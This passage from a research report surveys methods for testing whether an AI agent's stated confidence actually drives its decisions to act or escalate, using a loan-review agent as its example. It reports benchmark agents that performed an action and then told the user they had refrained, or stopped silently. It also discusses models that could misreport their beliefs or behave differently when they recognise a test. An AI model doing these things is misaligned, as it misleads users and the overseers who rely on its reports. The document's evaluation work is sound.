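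Some models weighted their own P(True) about as heavily as the supplied probability, so for them the test doesn't fully isolate the comparison with the threshold. When Moon replaced the question with a description of an unspecified quiz, average responsiveness rose to 0.18. Success on this test also doesn't always carry over to a model's choices about its own answers, and it didn't for Qwen3-14B or Phi-4.

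### Equal coverage and the choice of grader

It also matters which cases a model abstains on. Models that abstain at different rates are hard to compare directly, so Moon compared each model with a ranking that abstained equally often. Suppose the agent escalates 40 of 100 files, including 18 on which its prediction was right. If the 40 files with the lowest P(True) include only 15 on which it was right, the agent has made three more unnecessary escalations than it would have by following the ranking.

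Per hundred abstentions, Moon's models withheld an average of 6.8 more correct answers than they would have if the ranking by P(True) had determined when they abstained. But individual models ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and the average changed to 1.3 or 14.8 when Moon used two other methods to handle answers that changed between prompts. These results vary too much to show that the models failed to use the information they had about whether their answers were correct.

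Two of Moon's conclusions depended on the grader. The main grader was a language model that judged the content of each reply. The alternative was a fixed rule that matched answers against a list and counted an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". With the main grader, the models answered 6.2 points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, but with the fixed rule they answered 3.2 points less often. Only with the fixed rule did the models appear worse at choosing which questions to answer than a ranking based on asking them beforehand whether they knew the answer.

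In three of the four model families, nearly every abstention came later in the reply, so the fixed rule missed it. On 240 random replies, the main grader agreed with human-checked labels 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the fixed rule. Apart from the results on reversals, Moon's findings about the threshold itself held under both graders. A lender can avoid much of this difficulty because its software records whether the agent entered a decision or escalated the file. Measuring confidence involves similar choices. *Asking Is Not Enough* (Kim and Kang, 2026) finds that comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities depend on which words of the answer the researcher scores, and how.

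### One choice fits many beliefs

Suppose the prompt states no costs and the agent acts on a file. It may put its chance of being right at 0.6 and need 0.5 to act, or put it at 0.82 and need 0.75. Observing its choices on more files doesn't show which is true, because multiplying the odds of every belief and the odds of the threshold by the same number, here 3, leaves every choice unchanged. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) state the general problem in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which is that nobody can infer a model's costs from its choices without knowing its beliefs. Giving the agent a threshold solves this only if one assumes that the agent applies it, which is what the test is meant to establish.

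Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found two conditions that can be tested without assuming how bad each outcome is. One is that an agent's choice of action should reveal nothing more about whether its prediction is right than its stated confidence does. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.6 in its prediction for each of 100 files, then decides 50 of the files itself and escalates the other 50. Its predictions turn out right on 75% of the files it decided and 45% of those it escalated. The stated confidence is calibrated, since 60% of all the predictions were right, but the gap between the two groups shows that the agent chose which files to escalate using information that its stated confidence left out.

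The other condition is that the choice should depend on the stated probability. With two options, the share of files on which the agent acts must not fall as that probability rises. The researchers prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when its behaviour cannot be distinguished from that of a nearly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. "Nearly rational" allows for random variation in choices and for almost any preferences.

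One study tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In separate conversations, each model gave the probability of a condition and chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice carried information about the patient that the probability did not, though usually only a little. Adding the choice to the probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama. As the probability changed, the choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one. The other six were inconclusive.

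An agent that acts at random and writes random numbers also meets the information condition, so one needs both conditions. Meeting both shows only that the data don't contradict the stated beliefs. The researchers point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Smolin and Wilder deal with the ambiguity by using the reported probability to fix the scale of the hidden belief in their statistical model. To test whether one belief explains both reports and choices, they fitted this model on two subjects and two descriptions of the stakes, then predicted decisions for the remaining subject and description. Its predictions ranked cases almost perfectly for the most capable language models, but for weaker ones they were much worse than when it had been fitted to the same kind of decision. Adding a second hidden number did not improve predictions.

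Their study also shows why a test should take the number and the action from the same run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The 0.6 from one run of the loan agent may therefore be a poor guide to its confidence during another run.

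### Coherent numbers and undetected errors

Calibrated confidence numbers can still contradict one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) presents CoherenceBench, a collection of tests for such contradictions. One test uses questions such as where the director of a certain film was born, then adds the director's name to the prompt. This makes the question easier, so confidence should not fall. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, confidence, measured as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, fell on 31% of the questions.

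The model's stated confidence fell in only 4.9% of cases, but this doesn't show that the model was consistent, because nearly all of its numbers were close to 1 and had little room to differ. On another test, its confidence in all the answers to a question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5.1 on average. A check on an agent's stated confidence should therefore begin by confirming that the numbers vary.

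Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, also trained a model to avoid contradictions. They penalized it when someone could combine bets at its stated odds so that it was sure to lose. This improved coherence more than fine-tuning with the Brier score did. But an agent with perfectly coherent numbers could still escalate files at random, and in the medical tasks, models whose choices fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily have coherent probabilities. A model can also easily avoid contradicting itself by refusing to commit to either a claim or its opposite, as Mohammad and Hasan describe in *Coherence Under Commitment*.

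Internal probes might be an alternative to unreliable stated confidence. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems, and planted a wrong result in an earlier step of some. A linear probe on the activations distinguished these problems from clean ones with a pairwise score above 98%, and above 91% for types of error it had not been trained on. The models mostly stated either very high or very low confidence, and their answers were wrong about as often in both cases.

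Yet the same probe could not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. It scored between 47% and 53%, where chance is 50%. When Goel and colleagues had models redo the corrupted step, the probe raised far fewer alarms, but accuracy did not rise to match. If an agent states 0.95 confidence on a loan file and a probe detects a contradiction there, the number does not reflect everything the probe can detect. But the probe alone can't establish that the decision is wrong, or that the agent's choice depended on what the probe found.

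### Pairs that differ in one detail

Suppose two loan files are identical except that in one of them the payslip and the bank statement give different incomes. The agent should decide the consistent file and escalate the other. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs in 42 simulated software environments. The two versions in a pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail in the request, a tool that fails, or evidence that conflicts. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that ignores the difference and acts with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

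The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but correctly declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Success on one version of a pair did not make success on the other more likely. A high completion rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent will decline tasks when it should.

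Liu and colleagues found a particularly harmful failure by scoring both the log of the agent's actions and its final message. In 2.6% of the cases where it should have declined, the agent carried out the action and then told the user it had refrained. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of cases, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user it had stopped.

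The benchmark does not score stated confidence, so a good result wouldn't show that this confidence governed the model's actions. To test this, a lender would have to add a confidence field and record its value before each consequential action.

### A sequence of checks

No published study appears to have run all of these tests on one trained agent. The following sequence combines the separate experiments and applies them to the loan agent. It assumes that the agent makes a prediction, writes its confidence, then sees the threshold and chooses an action.

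| Check | What passing rules out | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds absent from training | A separate habit for each trained threshold | One internal estimate may drive both the number and the action |
| Reworded instructions | Dependence on one familiar sentence | Wordings that nobody tried |
| Edited numbers | A number that merely accompanies the action | The agent's own numbers may be wrong |
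| New tasks | A rule tied to loan files | The numbers may be poorly calibrated on those tasks |
| Pairs that differ in one detail | General caution or boldness | The agent may react to the detail and ignore its number |

For the threshold check, a developer who trained on 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 could test every file at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The agent's stated confidence should vary widely across the files, so that it can't pass by always acting. If none of 300 files shows a reversal, the developer can be 95% confident that the reversal rate on similar files is below about 1%. With 30 files, the limit is about 10%.

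The rewording check should include changes that should not matter, such as Moon's request for a short reply, which eliminated almost all of a fine-tuned model's abstention. It should also restate the threshold as a penalty. The developer has to compare both the stated confidence and the actions across wordings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that well-calibrated methods often give different confidence when the prompt changes, or fail to adjust it when the meaning of the answer changes.

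Editing the written number is the only test in the sequence that gives direct evidence that the number causes the action. The action should change only when an edit moves the number across the threshold. Each altered file needs a control in which the developer interrupts the agent in the same way but restores the number the agent wrote.

That control matters because inserting any probability can change how a model decides. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* inferred from each model's choices how heavily it penalized false alarms, missed diagnoses and deferrals. Putting a probability in the prompt changed these inferred penalties and raised the one for deferring. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, a single set of penalties explained 75% of choices when the prompt contained no probability and all of them when it contained the model's own earlier probability. If a developer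 compared files with an edited number to files with none, a shift in the agent's cut-off could be mistaken for a response to the number's value.

Some of the new tasks should have several steps, and some should involve actions that the agent can't undo. The developer should score whether the agent's numbers are accurate separately from whether its actions follow them.

It also helps to swap the numbers between the paired cases. If the agent writes 0.9 on the consistent file and 0.5 on the conflicting one, the developer can replace the 0.5 with 0.9. If the agent still escalates the conflicting file, it is reacting to the conflict itself. A lender might want that, but would then know that the number is not the only thing governing the choice.

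### When the agent has trained on the test

An agent may also pass because its training resembled the test. If a developer trains it on edited numbers, it could learn to follow the number only when its text shows signs of an interruption, and otherwise to decide from the file. Testing it on new files in the same format wouldn't reveal this. Liu and colleagues built a program that generates new pairs of tasks on demand, which guards against memorization, but the new pairs have the same structure as the old ones.

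Keeping an entire kind of test out of training would be safer. A developer could train with edits to the agent's own text and then test with a loan officer's correction, or train with stated thresholds and test with costs. Someone outside the training team could write the test wordings after training ends.

The lender can also check files from ordinary work, which have no special format for the agent to recognize. It would collect the files that the agent marked at about 0.6, including those the agent escalated, and have loan officers determine the right decision on each. If the agent's predictions were much better on the files it decided than on those it escalated, its number left out something that influenced its choice. This check takes longer than a laboratory test and, without edits, can't show that the number caused the action, but it covers the situations in which the lender relies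 on the number.
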